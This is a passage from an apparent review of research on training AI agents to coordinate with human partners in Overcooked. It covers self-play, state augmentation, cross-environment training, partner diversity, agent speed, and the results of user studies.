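The predictions fit that explanation but can't establish it. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. A model that is 99% sure of its prediction and right 70% of the time would average a penalty of about 2.1 if every miss received the maximum penalty, which is worse than guessing at random. A self-play agent could therefore score badly largely because it nearly always acts the same way in the same situation. Its policy may also be more or less arbitrary in situations it never encountered in training, which would make it both predict people badly and play badly there, without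 either failure causing the other.

### Waiting at the wrong pot

Carroll and colleagues also watched the games and described a few recurring failures, though they present these descriptions as speculation. The failures were similar with the proxy and with real people.

The Asymmetric Advantages layout has two pots. People use both, but the self-play agents learned to use only the top one. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the self-play agent stood waiting for them to deliver a soup from the top one. The human-model agent had learned to use either pot, depending on the state of the kitchen.

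In Coordination Ring, a self-play or population agent usually expected movement in only one direction, clockwise or counterclockwise, for any given part of the job. People had no fixed preference, so they often met the agent head-on. The agent then kept walking into them until they gave way.

The human-model agent was more flexible and could lead in one part of the job and follow in another. When carrying a dish to a finished soup, it took the shorter route even if someone was in the way, but when taking onions to the pots, it tended to go whichever way the person had chosen. Its training partner never adapted during a game, so the agent could not learn to rely on people to learn its habits.

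These failures can occur even when the human is skilled. A person who fills the bottom pot or walks clockwise may be playing well, but the agent assumes its partner will make the same choices as its copy. This is why Carroll and colleagues often describe the faulty assumption as a partner who is optimal "or similar" to the agent. The slow movement that disrupted the coupled planner is a better example of people falling short of optimal play.

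### A human partner or just a noisy one?

The waiting agent at the top pot also suggests a different explanation, which Carroll and colleagues raise themselves. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters many more situations. Perhaps the benefit comes only from this variety, not from the clone's resemblance to a human.

The researchers thought it unlikely that the self-play agents failed because they lacked experience of the situations they encountered. Training in a population is supposed to make agents more robust than self-play does, yet the population agents had the same trouble. The coupled planner also did badly with the human proxy, even though a planner works out what to do from whatever situation it is in and so can't suffer from a lack of experience.

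The argument from populations is fairly weak, because three agents that learn together are unlikely to encounter much variety in one another's behavior. The planning tests provide better evidence, which answers a reviewer's question about what they added to the paper by Carroll and colleagues. Unfamiliar situations can't explain the coupled planner's drop in score, so expecting the wrong behavior must be able to lower the score by itself. However, this doesn't show that wrong expectations caused most of the self-play agents' loss, since those agents could have had both problems. The planning tests also can't show that an approximate human model helps for the proposed reason, because the planner that had one got stuck.

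A more direct test would train an agent with a partner that is as random as the clone but not modeled on people. If that agent did equally well with people, the human data would be unnecessary. The researchers added a comparison with "noisy optimality" in their response to the reviewers. This assumption from earlier work holds that people mostly choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes. Strouse and colleagues later trained agents without human data that outperformed agents trained with a behavior-cloned partner, which shows that a human model isn't the only way to prepare an agent for people.

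Carroll and colleagues left open the possibility that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of situations would recover most of the lost performance. They noted that they had trained a separate agent for each kitchen. An agent that had to cope with any kitchen couldn't rely on always using the top pot. It might need more general ways of coordinating, and these might be the ones that people use. They wanted to try training such an agent next, and Jha and colleagues later ran a similar experiment in which self-play produced good partners for people.

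## Unfamiliar situations and conflicting conventions

A self-play agent can do badly with a new partner because it meets a situation that never came up in training. Two copies that have found a good routine mostly repeat it, so they may hardly ever see a plate left on a counter or a partner standing at the second pot. *State coverage* is the extent to which training included the situations that can arise with a new partner. Poor coverage is a different fault from expecting the wrong behavior, because an agent could predict its partner perfectly and still not know what to do.

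Much of the research on coverage uses *cross-play*, in which researchers pair agents from separate training runs to test them with unfamiliar partners. They compare the resulting scores with self-play scores, which agents earn with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues give three possible reasons for a gap between the two. Some training runs may have produced poor players. The agents may be skilled but brittle, so that a partner who takes a slightly different route or arrives a moment later leads them into situations they can't handle. Finally, the agents may follow incompatible conventions, which is the only one of the three cases that the researchers call a true coordination challenge.

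### The button game

To show that agents can fail in cross-play when there is nothing to coordinate, Gessler and colleagues use a guessing game. Alice sees a pet, which is either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice presses one of $N$ buttons, and one of $2N$ light bulbs comes on where Bob can see it. If she presses button $a$, the bulb that lights up is number

$$2a + b,$$

where $b$ is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Both players gain 10 points if Bob guesses right and lose 10 if he guesses wrong.

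Button 3, for example, lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. An even-numbered bulb always means a cat and an odd-numbered bulb always means a dog, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses, and the players don't need a convention.

The researchers trained ten pairs of agents by self-play. The pairs succeeded together, but the agents did badly with partners from other runs. Each Alice had come to favor particular buttons, so her Bob had learned the meanings of only some bulbs. His responses to the others were more or less arbitrary, and such guesses earn about zero on average.

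The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, and he got a perfect score in every pairing. The random Alice was a poor model of the other Alices, who had favorite buttons, but she showed him every bulb. In this game, Bob didn't need an accurate model of his partner if he had seen every bulb in training.

### Starting from other agents' games

Gessler and colleagues then tested how much of the cross-play gap in Overcooked has the same cause. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten by a version that changes only where each training game starts:

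1. Every agent plays games with every other agent, and the researchers save every tenth state.
2. Each agent trains with its own copy, as in ordinary self-play, but every game starts from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. The agents play one another again to produce a fresh set of states, and training continues from those. The cycle runs ten times.

The researchers call this *state augmentation*. It uses the same total amount of training as ordinary self-play. The augmented agents practice in situations that strangers create, but their training partner is still a copy that improves along with them. The method therefore exposes agents to more situations without removing the assumption that their partner is optimal.

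These are the average scores, at 20 points per soup:

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
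| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

In Forced Coordination, wider coverage nearly closed the gap. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, a sizable gap remained, but cross-play scores more than doubled. The gap shrank by less than cross-play scores rose because the augmented agents also played better with their own copies.

Results varied widely around the averages. Some pairs of ordinary agents did as well in cross-play as in self-play, while others delivered almost nothing. After state augmentation, no pair failed completely. This fits the idea that ordinary agents are brittle and perform well until something unfamiliar happens.

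Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage explains most of the gap and that the original Overcooked is therefore a bad test of coordination with new partners. That seems right for most of these pairings, but the experiment favored state augmentation. The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested together, so each agent had practiced in the situations its test partners tended to create. A partner from outside the group could create different ones.

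State augmentation may also teach agents to go along with other conventions. Suppose a saved state has both chefs halfway round Coordination Ring, moving clockwise. An agent that normally goes counterclockwise may find that continuing clockwise is the quickest way to finish the soup. It has then learned to follow another convention, even though its partner was a copy of itself. Some of the improvement that looks like better coverage could therefore come from greater flexibility about direction.

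The remaining gap of 71 in Coordination Ring isn't necessarily caused by conflicting conventions either. Some augmented agents found more efficient ways of playing and scored around 300 with their own copies, well above the average of 269. If one of these agents played with a less efficient one, the pair might score less than 300 even if their conventions matched.

The size of the original gap also depends on details of training. Kang and colleagues trained ten self-play agents per layout with the same general algorithm and got much larger gaps: 246 in Coordination Ring, 190 in Forced Coordination, 126 in Counter Circuit, and 66 in Cramped Room, where the original gap was near zero. In Forced Coordination, their agents scored 200 with their own copies but only 10 in cross-play.

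### Agents that all make the same choice

All of these scores come from pairs of agents. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, the agents that Gessler and colleagues trained were almost perfectly interchangeable, but Carroll and colleagues had seen self-play agents struggle with human partners in both kitchens. The near-zero gap between agents can't explain that difficulty.

Agents may do well in cross-play just because they have all learned the same habits. Ten agents that use only the top pot in Asymmetric Advantages could get perfect cross-play scores, but all would stand waiting while a person filled the bottom pot. Jha and colleagues raise the same concern about agents that all happen to walk clockwise, so they also test agents with partners trained by different methods.

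Gessler and colleagues played Cramped Room with the agents from the 2019 study and found that the agents stopped making progress if a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it back down, although they could still have made more soup. The agent trained with a human model had similar problems.

This looks like poor coverage, but cross-play might never reveal it if none of the agents leaves plates lying around. State augmentation wouldn't necessarily fix it either, because its saved states also come from agents' games. Training needs states from human play or some other source of variety to cover the situations people create.

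The experiment with saved states therefore supports the claim that most of the loss between skilled self-play agents in these kitchens comes from unfamiliar situations. It doesn't measure how much each cause contributes to the loss when agents play with people, who may be slow or make mistakes as well as doing unfamiliar things. The coupled planner's losses in 2019 also suggest that coverage isn't the only cause.

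### Conventions that clash

Two teams can behave differently and still have compatible conventions. If they divide the cooking in the same way but walk different routes, their members may be able to swap places without losing any points. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) therefore judges conventions by their cross-play score, which is the score when members of different teams play together. A high score means the difference between the conventions is trivial, while a low score means an agent that knows only one of them will struggle with a partner who follows the other.

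The CoMeDi method trains a series of teams. Each new team gains reward for doing well with its own members and loses reward for doing well with members of the earlier team most compatible with it. On its own, this rule encourages cheating. A chef might put a plate in an odd place at the start, as a secret handshake, and deliberately ruin the game if the partner doesn't give the expected response. The new team's convention would then look incompatible with the earlier team's even if both teams otherwise cooked the same way.

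To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues add training games that begin with a random mixture of moves from both teams and then switch to self-play without warning. An agent that sabotages the first part of the game can therefore lower its own score in self-play. Finally, they train one agent to play well with partners who use any of the conventions they have found.

In tests with 25 people in Coordination Ring, this agent's average score was 3.68, compared with 2.08 for an ordinary self-play agent and 3.25 for people playing with an expert human partner. An agent made by the same method without the mixed games scored 2.48. Knowing several conventions therefore helped only a little when some came from teams that had learned to sabotage strangers.

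Sarkar and colleagues classified 5,000 situations from people's games with the CoMeDi agent to see which conventions the people used. Just under half of the situations clearly fitted one of eight conventions. By this measure, 20 people mostly followed the convention that ordinary self-play had found, three mostly followed another and two mostly followed a third, but nobody followed one perfectly.

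Most people here seemed to favor the self-play agent's own convention, yet that agent still had the lowest average score. This is surprising if self-play agents fail mainly because they choose a convention that people don't use. Players complained that the agent blocked them or stood around the onions doing nothing, which sounds more like an agent that can't cope with small departures from its routine. However, the classification of players' conventions comes from games with a different agent, which may have nudged them toward the convention it handled best. For the five people who mostly used other conventions, a clash of conventions is a more plausible explanation.

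### When only one chef knows the recipe

In the original kitchens, both players can see everything that matters. Gessler and colleagues made a harder version, OvercookedV2, in which each chef's view may be limited to nearby squares and soups can have different recipes. In the new test layouts, only one chef can see which recipe to make, and the other has to find out. The team can lose 20 points for delivering the wrong soup, so scores can be negative.

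They tested three kinds of layout. In the simpler version of each, the average scores were:

| Layout | How the other chef can find out | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | The informed chef can press a button that reveals the recipe, at a cost | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | Both chefs learn whether a delivery was correct | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
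| Demo Cook | The informed chef puts ingredients in the pot | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

The self-play agents invented signals, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the middle counter. This reduces the reward less than pressing the button does, and it works when the partner is a copy of the agent. A new partner doesn't know what the signal means, so the team may stall or keep delivering the wrong soup. More varied starting states can't fully solve this problem, because training with copies still rewards the signal more than the button.

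State augmentation helped most in Demo Cook, perhaps because an ingredient in the pot is informative no matter who put it there, like an odd-numbered bulb in the button game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* still uses the simple Demo Cook layout to test whether agents can learn from a partner's behavior. In the larger versions of all three layouts, state augmentation changed cross-play scores by at most about 20 points.

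Gessler and colleagues also tried training agents with a population of past self-play agents, and shuffling the recipe ingredients during training so that agents can't rely on arbitrary labels. With unfamiliar partners, neither method came close to ordinary self-play scores. The test layouts are especially hard for an agent with a fixed signal, because it may have to work out a new one with each partner. The experiments involved no people, so it isn't clear how often a human partner would understand an agent's signals or teach it better ones.

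### Self-play in many kitchens

A more general way to improve coverage is to keep changing the kitchen. Jha and colleagues did this, much as Carroll and colleagues had proposed, with a method called Cross-Environment Cooperation, or CEC. Its training objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[ J(\pi, \pi; m) \right],$$

where $m$ is one environment, $\mathcal{M}$ is the distribution of environments used in training and $J(\pi, \pi; m)$ is the score that two copies earn in $m$. This is ordinary self-play averaged over many environments. The agent never trains with anyone but its copy.

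The researchers first tried the method in a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares, each equally far from both agents. They lose 1 point every step and get 3 points for each step they stand on different green squares. If the squares are above and below the agents, the first agent can take the upper square and the second the lower, or the reverse. Both plans are equally good, as in the corridor, so two agents from separate self-play runs may head for the same square.

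For CEC training, Jha and colleagues moved the agents' starting positions and the green squares at random between games. They left out the original arrangement and used it for testing. A perfect partner would need three steps to reach a square and could then earn $3 - 1 = 2$ points on each of the remaining 97 steps, for a total of

$$-3 + 97 \times 2 = 191.$$

That is 0.955 of the 200 points a pair would earn by standing on the squares for all 100 steps. CEC agents scored 0.931 on this scale with partners from other training runs, although they had never seen the arrangement. Agents trained with a varied population in the original arrangement did fairly well with new partners there but failed when the squares moved.

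Changing the grid probably helps because it makes some arbitrary habits useless. "Always go up" is a complete strategy in the original arrangement, but it fails when the squares are side by side. An agent that must handle any arrangement has to pay attention to where the squares and the other agent are. A rule such as "take the square your partner isn't heading for" works in every grid and with unfamiliar partners.

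CEC's advantage shrank when the game had more solutions. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares, so that the agents could succeed on either the green pair or the pink pair. CEC's score on the fixed arrangement fell to 0.404, still above the 0.251 for training with a population and the 0.083 for ordinary self-play. CEC agents often failed to match each other's choices.

For Overcooked, the researchers built a generator that keeps only the walls of one of the five original kitchens. It then puts at least one onion pile, plate pile, pot and serving counter where the chefs can use them, adds a second set of these objects, chooses where the chefs start and rotates some kitchens by 90 degrees. The generator can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens, far more than the 6,000 layouts in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), which also trained agents across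 generated kitchens.

Jha and colleagues excluded the five original kitchens from the CEC agents' training. After 3 billion timesteps, these agents still had a higher average cross-play score in those kitchens than agents trained specifically in them. In 100 other new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen with two methods designed for unfamiliar partners scored zero. They had apparently learned movements for one floor plan rather than how to make soup in general.

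Agents trained in many kitchens can also handle both directions of movement in Counter Circuit. One ordinary self-play agent circled clockwise and left more of the work to the chef at the top, while another circled counterclockwise and left more to the chef at the bottom. These two struggled together, but a CEC agent could work with either. It spent most of its time near the pots, onions and other useful objects, whereas each ordinary agent kept to a fairly fixed route and visited at most one of the two pots.

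### Eighty people in two kitchens

Jha and colleagues then tested their agents with 80 people, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. Each person played several 200-timestep games with different kinds of agent, in random order, and rated the agent after each game.

CEC agents scored higher with people than ordinary self-play agents, even though the ordinary agents had trained in the test kitchen and the CEC agents had not. They also significantly outscored agents trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues, which uses frozen partners at several levels of skill. They scored lower than agents trained by the method of Yan and colleagues, in which the training partner keeps making random mistakes.

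People nevertheless preferred playing with the CEC agents, rating them the most adaptable and least frustrating. The CEC agents also bumped into people less often than the others did. After another 100 million timesteps of self-play in the test kitchen, CEC agents received significantly higher overall ratings than agents trained with Yan and colleagues' method.

The high ratings and the lower scores may have the same cause. Jha and colleagues noticed that CEC agents tended to get out of a person's way even when this lowered the team's score. The agents also adapted to what people were doing, which is pleasant but can be inefficient when a person has chosen a poor plan. An agent that just follows its own routine can deliver more soup while annoying its partner.

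Results from pairs of agents are less consistent. In separate experiments, Kang and colleagues also found that CEC improved on ordinary self-play in cross-play, but its scores were modest:

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | CEC | Strouse and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 52 | 107 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 175 | 166 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 219 | 227 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 81 | 140 |

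Here the method with frozen partners beat CEC in three of the four kitchens, whereas Jha and colleagues had found that CEC did better on average. The difference in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit is too large to safely conclude that changing the kitchen works better than changing the partner.

Kang and colleagues trained agents in a single kitchen with partners that avoid certain states. These agents got higher cross-play scores than either method, including 316 in Coordination Ring and 168 in Counter Circuit, and also did best with 40 human participants in all five layouts. An agent can therefore get the varied experience it needs from partners that are forced to take different routes, without any change to the kitchen.

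### Varying the partner as well

Jha and colleagues combined varied kitchens with varied partners by adding random mistakes to the partner's actions in CEC training. The average cross-play score in the five original kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. Training was also noisier and earned about half as much reward. The researchers suggest that the agent probably needed a larger network and more time to learn from so much variation at once.

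A successor to CEC managed to combine the two. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, call their method Cross-Environment Co-Play, or CECP. They first train several CEC agents separately and keep early, middle and late versions of each. They then freeze these agents and train a new one with them in a changing series of kitchens:

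$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\; \pi_p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[ J(\pi, \pi_p; m) \right],$$

where $\pi_p$ is a partner's policy and $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of frozen partners. The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like at the next timestep. To do this well, it has to anticipate its partner's move.

Zhang and colleagues added partners because self-play agents still form conventions when the environment keeps changing. They demonstrated this with a foraging task in which two agents must both reach the same goal, out of two, and stay there. When the goals were in new places, CEC agents did well with copies of themselves but much worse with a new partner, scoring about half as much as CECP agents. Moving the goals doesn't determine which one the pair should choose, so agents from different training runs can learn different rules for choosing.

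The same thing happened in Overcooked. In one corner of Coordination Ring, a chef holding an onion could go up to start moving clockwise or right to start moving counterclockwise, and the CEC agents were split between the two. The researchers also measured how much the agents' choices differed in the same situation, averaged over the original kitchens. The CEC agents scored 0.299, almost as varied as a population of agents trained in individual kitchens, which scored 0.309. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as taking different routes to the same pot, but the foraging results show that others can matter a great deal.

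Zhang and colleagues tested CECP with 73 people, who each played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one game of 200 timesteps with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. On average, the CECP agents scored significantly higher than the others, including CEC and CoMeDi. People also rated them as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said they got in the way less often. As in the earlier study, the agents had not trained in the test kitchens.

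The CECP agents had learned to respond to their partners' skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the top pot has two onions, the right pot has one, and the agent is holding an onion closer to the right pot. The agent tends to use the right pot with a well-trained partner, which it can expect to bring another onion, but with a poorly trained partner it tends to go to the top pot and complete the soup there. An agent that always assumed a skilled partner would have no reason to treat the two partners differently.

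The comparison supports CECP as a whole, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the varied partners. CECP also adds the prediction task, and removing that task clearly lowered scores in games between agents. The people in the study played only with the full version. The new agent also trains for 3 billion timesteps of its own after its partners are trained, so CECP uses far more computation than a single CEC agent.

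### Does self-play fail with people?

Self-play doesn't have to produce an agent that can work only with its own copy, so the usual claim is too broad. Ordinary self-play in one fixed kitchen does produce agents that are often poor partners for people, and the newer experiments don't contradict this. But CEC also uses self-play, and people liked its agents better than several alternatives.

This weakens the explanation based on assumed optimality, but perhaps less than it first appears to. A CEC agent's partner improves along with it, as in ordinary self-play, so training still moves toward a perfectly skilled partner. However, Jha and colleagues report that their agents were still improving after 3 billion timesteps. An agent that keeps entering new kitchens probably keeps seeing its copy hesitate and make mistakes for much longer than an agent trained in only one. Changing the kitchen may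 therefore prepare agents for imperfect partners as well as for unfamiliar situations.

The scores with people also suggest that training with a learning copy could be improved. Yan and colleagues' method, which adds mistakes to the copy's play, outscored CEC in one study, and CECP, which includes partners from early in training, outscored CEC in the other. Both methods differ from CEC in other ways. The CECP study included neither Yan and colleagues' method nor an ordinary self-play agent, so the two experiments are not enough to rank all of these agents.

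Neither study included an agent trained with a human model, so the advantage that such agents had over ordinary self-play in 2019 still stands. But a designer without human data can now vary the kitchen, the partners or both during training, so collecting human data is worthwhile only if a human model improves on agents trained that way.

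## Slow and unskilled partners

A person can share an agent's goal and even its plan but still be too slow or clumsy to do their part on time. In 2019, the coupled planner had this problem because its plans assumed that the proxy human would move faster than the proxy actually did. Even when a partner shares the agent's goal, assuming that the partner is able means assuming both speed and skill. Speed is easier to study because researchers can slow an agent down without changing anything else about it.

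### One agent at two speeds

In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (2026), Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez trained one policy by self-play for 5 million timesteps and had people play Overcooked-AI with it. In their first study, the agent acted on every frame. In the second, the same policy waited between actions, for intervals sampled from games between two people.

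The study recruited 436 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded anyone who had missing data, didn't finish the games or didn't do the cooking tasks. This left 62 pairs of people who played together, 91 people who played with the fast agent, and 85 who played with the slowed one. Everyone played 20 games and earned $3 plus 20 cents for every soup their team delivered.

The researchers then divided the mixed team's score by the score of the better unmixed team:

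$$\hat{p} = \frac{X_{HA}}{\max(X_H, X_A)}.$$

Here $X_{HA}$ is the score of a person paired with the agent, $X_H$ is the score of two people, and $X_A$ is the score of two copies of the agent. A ratio above 1 would mean that the mixed team beat both alternatives. The ratio was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slowed one.

Part of this rise comes from the denominator, the score of two agents playing together. Two fast agents outscored two people, but two slowed agents did only about as well as two people. If two people deliver 10 soups, a person with the slowed agent delivers about 7.5. A person with the fast agent delivers 13% of what two fast agents deliver, which is also about 7.5 if two fast agents deliver 58. So mixed teams delivered more soup with the slowed agent only if two fast agents delivered less than about 5.8 times as much as two people. Roessling and colleagues conclude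 that slowing the agent did not improve overall team performance. At both speeds, mixed teams scored below two people and below two agents.

The division of labor did change. With the fast agent, people did more of the pot filling, plating and delivering than their partner. With the slowed agent, roles were clearer, as the agent concentrated on the onions while people did more of the plating and delivering. Roessling and colleagues also measured how evenly the two players shared the work by dividing the team's reward by the players' individual contributions. This measure rose from 1.27 to 1.39, a fairly large difference given how much teams varied ($d = 0.73$).

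The agent could act on every frame but did less work than a person, probably because its training partner also acted on every frame. From one frame to the next, a person who presses a few keys per second looks like a chef frozen in place, and the agent had little experience of that. When the agent slows down, the person again takes roughly one action for each of the agent's. Roessling and colleagues give this as a limitation and suggest training agents at many different speeds. Their result shows that a speed mismatch can ruin the performance of a policy trained without one, but a fast agent trained with slow partners might do much better.

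The study also tested only one policy. The researchers excluded 102 of the 226 people in the human-only condition, compared with 10 of the 101 who played with the fast agent and 24 of the 109 who played with the slowed one. The human pairs who remained may have been unusually committed, which would make the mixed teams look worse by comparison.

### Partners with human reaction times

A designer can also make the training partner slow. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, tried this in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently on a pad. In their version, one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

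Each training partner takes 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it sees, another 60 to 80 to press a key, and 120 to 150 to recover before the next input. It also does not detect small changes in speed or tilt. The researchers took these limits from studies of human perception and movement and varied them slightly across the 45 partners. The partners learned the game under these limits, so they play competently but react slowly.

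The agent trained with slow partners averaged 251 points when playing with four kinds of unfamiliar artificial partners, while the agent trained with partners at several skill levels averaged 244. Every agent scored lowest with slow partners, but the agent trained with slow partners scored about 21 points higher with them than the one trained on varied skill. Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 people play with these agents, but the benefit for human partners has not yet been tested.

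### Fictitious Co-Play

The method that varies partners' skill is *Fictitious Co-Play*, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021. This is the method with 32 separate self-play agents, each frozen at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. The weaker copies cost no extra training. The new agent plays each game with a random one of these 96 partners, so it is learning a best response to the whole pool,

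$$\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96} J(\pi, \pi_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy of partner $i$. The separate training runs supply different conventions, and the saved copies supply different levels of skill.

Freezing the partners breaks the assumption of an able teammate. The joint plan described earlier gives a reward of 8 if the partner does its part and 1 if it doesn't. In self-play, the partner learns to do its part, so the plan becomes worth 8. Now suppose the untrained partners do their part half the time, the half-trained ones three quarters of the time and the experts always. The average is 0.75, so the plan is worth $1 + 7 \times 0.75 = 6.25$, however long training lasts. An agent that can't tell the partners apart would choose a safe option worth 7 instead. The agent in the experiment had a memory, so it could also learn to recognize which kind of partner it had and choose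 accordingly.

Here are the full results of leaving out the weaker copies, as average deliveries in games of 540 timesteps across the five kitchens:

| Test partner | All three skill levels | Experts only | Experts only, with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy human | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

An untrained partner helps very little, so an agent that still delivers 8.6 soups must be doing nearly as much as one chef can do alone. The agent trained only with experts delivered one soup. It had apparently come to depend on a partner that did its share, or at least kept out of the way.

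The last column comes from a pool of experts with different neural networks, some with memory and some without, and some much smaller than others. This pool recovered 2.3 of the 5.9 deliveries lost with the proxy human, so part of the benefit of the weaker copies may just come from variety. But the smaller networks may also have made some of the experts less skilled.

A test of how many partners the method needs gives a stronger reason to think that skill matters. With only four self-play agents, and so 12 partners in all, the new agent delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy human. A pool of 32 experts led to only 4.7, even though 32 separate training runs should contain many more conventions than four. Increasing the number of self-play agents from four to 32 added only about two deliveries, and going to 128 added almost nothing.

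### What people made of it

For the human study, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, another online marketplace for paid studies. Each person played 20 one-minute games, with kitchens and agents in random order. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. They earned 10 cents for each dish.

People delivered more soup with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that all learned together, or an agent trained with a cloned human model, as in 2019 ($p < .001$ in each comparison). The agent trained with the cloned model still outscored the self-play agent. As before, leaving out the weaker copies lowered the score significantly.

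People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, but its advantage over the agent trained with a human model was only just significant ($p = .047$). In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, they sometimes preferred a different partner.

The recordings suggest that the Fictitious Co-Play agent did well partly because it kept moving around people who stood still. People stood still most of the time, as untrained partners and human clones often do but self-play copies rarely do. The agent moved in about 35% of timesteps, more than the other agents did in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. It also used both pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one. Several participants complained of partners that got stuck until the person moved.

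The human model in this comparison was built from little data, though. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and split them between the clone used in training and the proxy used in tests. The rival agent trained with a single clone, while Fictitious Co-Play trained with 96 partners. The experiment shows that many weak and strong artificial partners can prepare an agent better than one rough human model, but it leaves open how well several good human models would do.

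### Competent partners who take a detour

An untrained agent is an extreme example of a bad partner. Most people quickly learn to make soup but take longer routes than they need to. Kang and colleagues' state-blocking method trains agents with partners that behave roughly this way.

Each partner loses points for getting close to a blocked state, such as standing in a certain corner with an onion, so it learns the best way of making soup that avoids that state. Its play is competent but usually a little worse than optimal. The agent loses no points near the blocked state and isn't told which state it is. It trains with such a partner half the time and with a copy of itself the other half, and both kinds of partner occasionally make random moves.

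Some states can't be blocked without making the partner useless. A chef who avoids picking up plates will never serve a soup. The method therefore estimates how much each blocked state $\tilde{s}$ would lower the expected score, $\Delta V(\tilde{s})$, and chooses states with probability

$$P(\tilde{s}) \propto e^{-\beta \Delta V(\tilde{s})}.$$

At the start of training $\beta$ is 0, so every state is equally likely. It then rises to 1, which makes the most damaging choices rare. Choosing states with equal probability throughout training lowered the cross-play score in Counter Circuit from 168 to 119. Training with very unskilled partners therefore seems to have hurt performance here, although Strouse and colleagues included such partners on purpose. However, cross-play partners are all fully trained, so this test can't show whether that training would have helped the agent play with beginners.

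Forty people then played 35 one-minute games each, with seven kinds of agent in five kitchens. They didn't know which agent they had, and the researchers balanced the order. The state-blocking agent had the fewest collisions per delivery, and people gave it the highest ratings for coordination. The results for four of the agents, averaged over the kitchens, include a surprise:

| Agent | Partners in training | Cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
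|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | Its own copy | 154 | 1.2 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Frozen agents at three stages | 224 | 1.4 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | Its own copy, with random mistakes | 126 | 2.6 |
| State blocking | Its own copy and detouring partners, both with random mistakes | 279 | 2.9 |

Yan and colleagues' method had the lowest cross-play score of the four but nearly matched the best method when playing with people. Cross-play scores depend partly on how good the partners are, so they don't measure flexibility alone. Still, one possible explanation is that trained agents mostly differ in their routes and conventions, while people also hesitate and make mistakes. If so, practice with random mistakes would help much more with people than with other agents. The detours added a great deal in cross-play, but only about 0.3 deliveries per game with people.

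Fictitious Co-Play did barely better than self-play here, but Kang and colleagues used a weaker version of it, so this is not a clear failure to replicate the 2021 result. They trained ten agents for 30 million timesteps and saved copies after 10, 20 and 30 million, so the pool contained no untrained partners. They also gave their own method an advantage by tuning its settings separately for each kitchen.

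### Do weak machines make human mistakes?

All of these methods substitute artificial weakness for human weakness. Chess is a good test of how similar the two are, because millions of games by players at every level have been recorded. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used these records to check how often various programs choose the move a person actually made.

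One of the programs was Leela, which learned chess by self-play. The researchers tested copies from different stages of its training, much like the saved copies in Fictitious Co-Play. The weakest copy matched at most 26% of human moves, while a much stronger copy matched about 40%, whether the people were weak or strong players. Stopping self-play early evidently produces a weak program that doesn't play like weak humans.

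Maia, a version of Leela trained on human games, matched 46% to 53% of human players' moves. Each Maia model was most accurate for players near the skill level it was trained on. Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did.

In Overcooked, an agent often doesn't need to know exactly which mistake is coming, because very different mistakes all make the onion arrive late. An agent that checks whether the onion has arrived can cope with all of them. Fictitious Co-Play would have a serious problem if its agents had to predict the exact mistake. Zhang and colleagues found some direct evidence that weak people and weak machines have something in common. They trained a classifier to tell, from the internal state of one of their CECP agents, whether its partner was an early, middle or late copy, and then applied it to games with people. The people it labeled as late copies reported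 the most experience with Overcooked on average, although the match between label and experience was loose.

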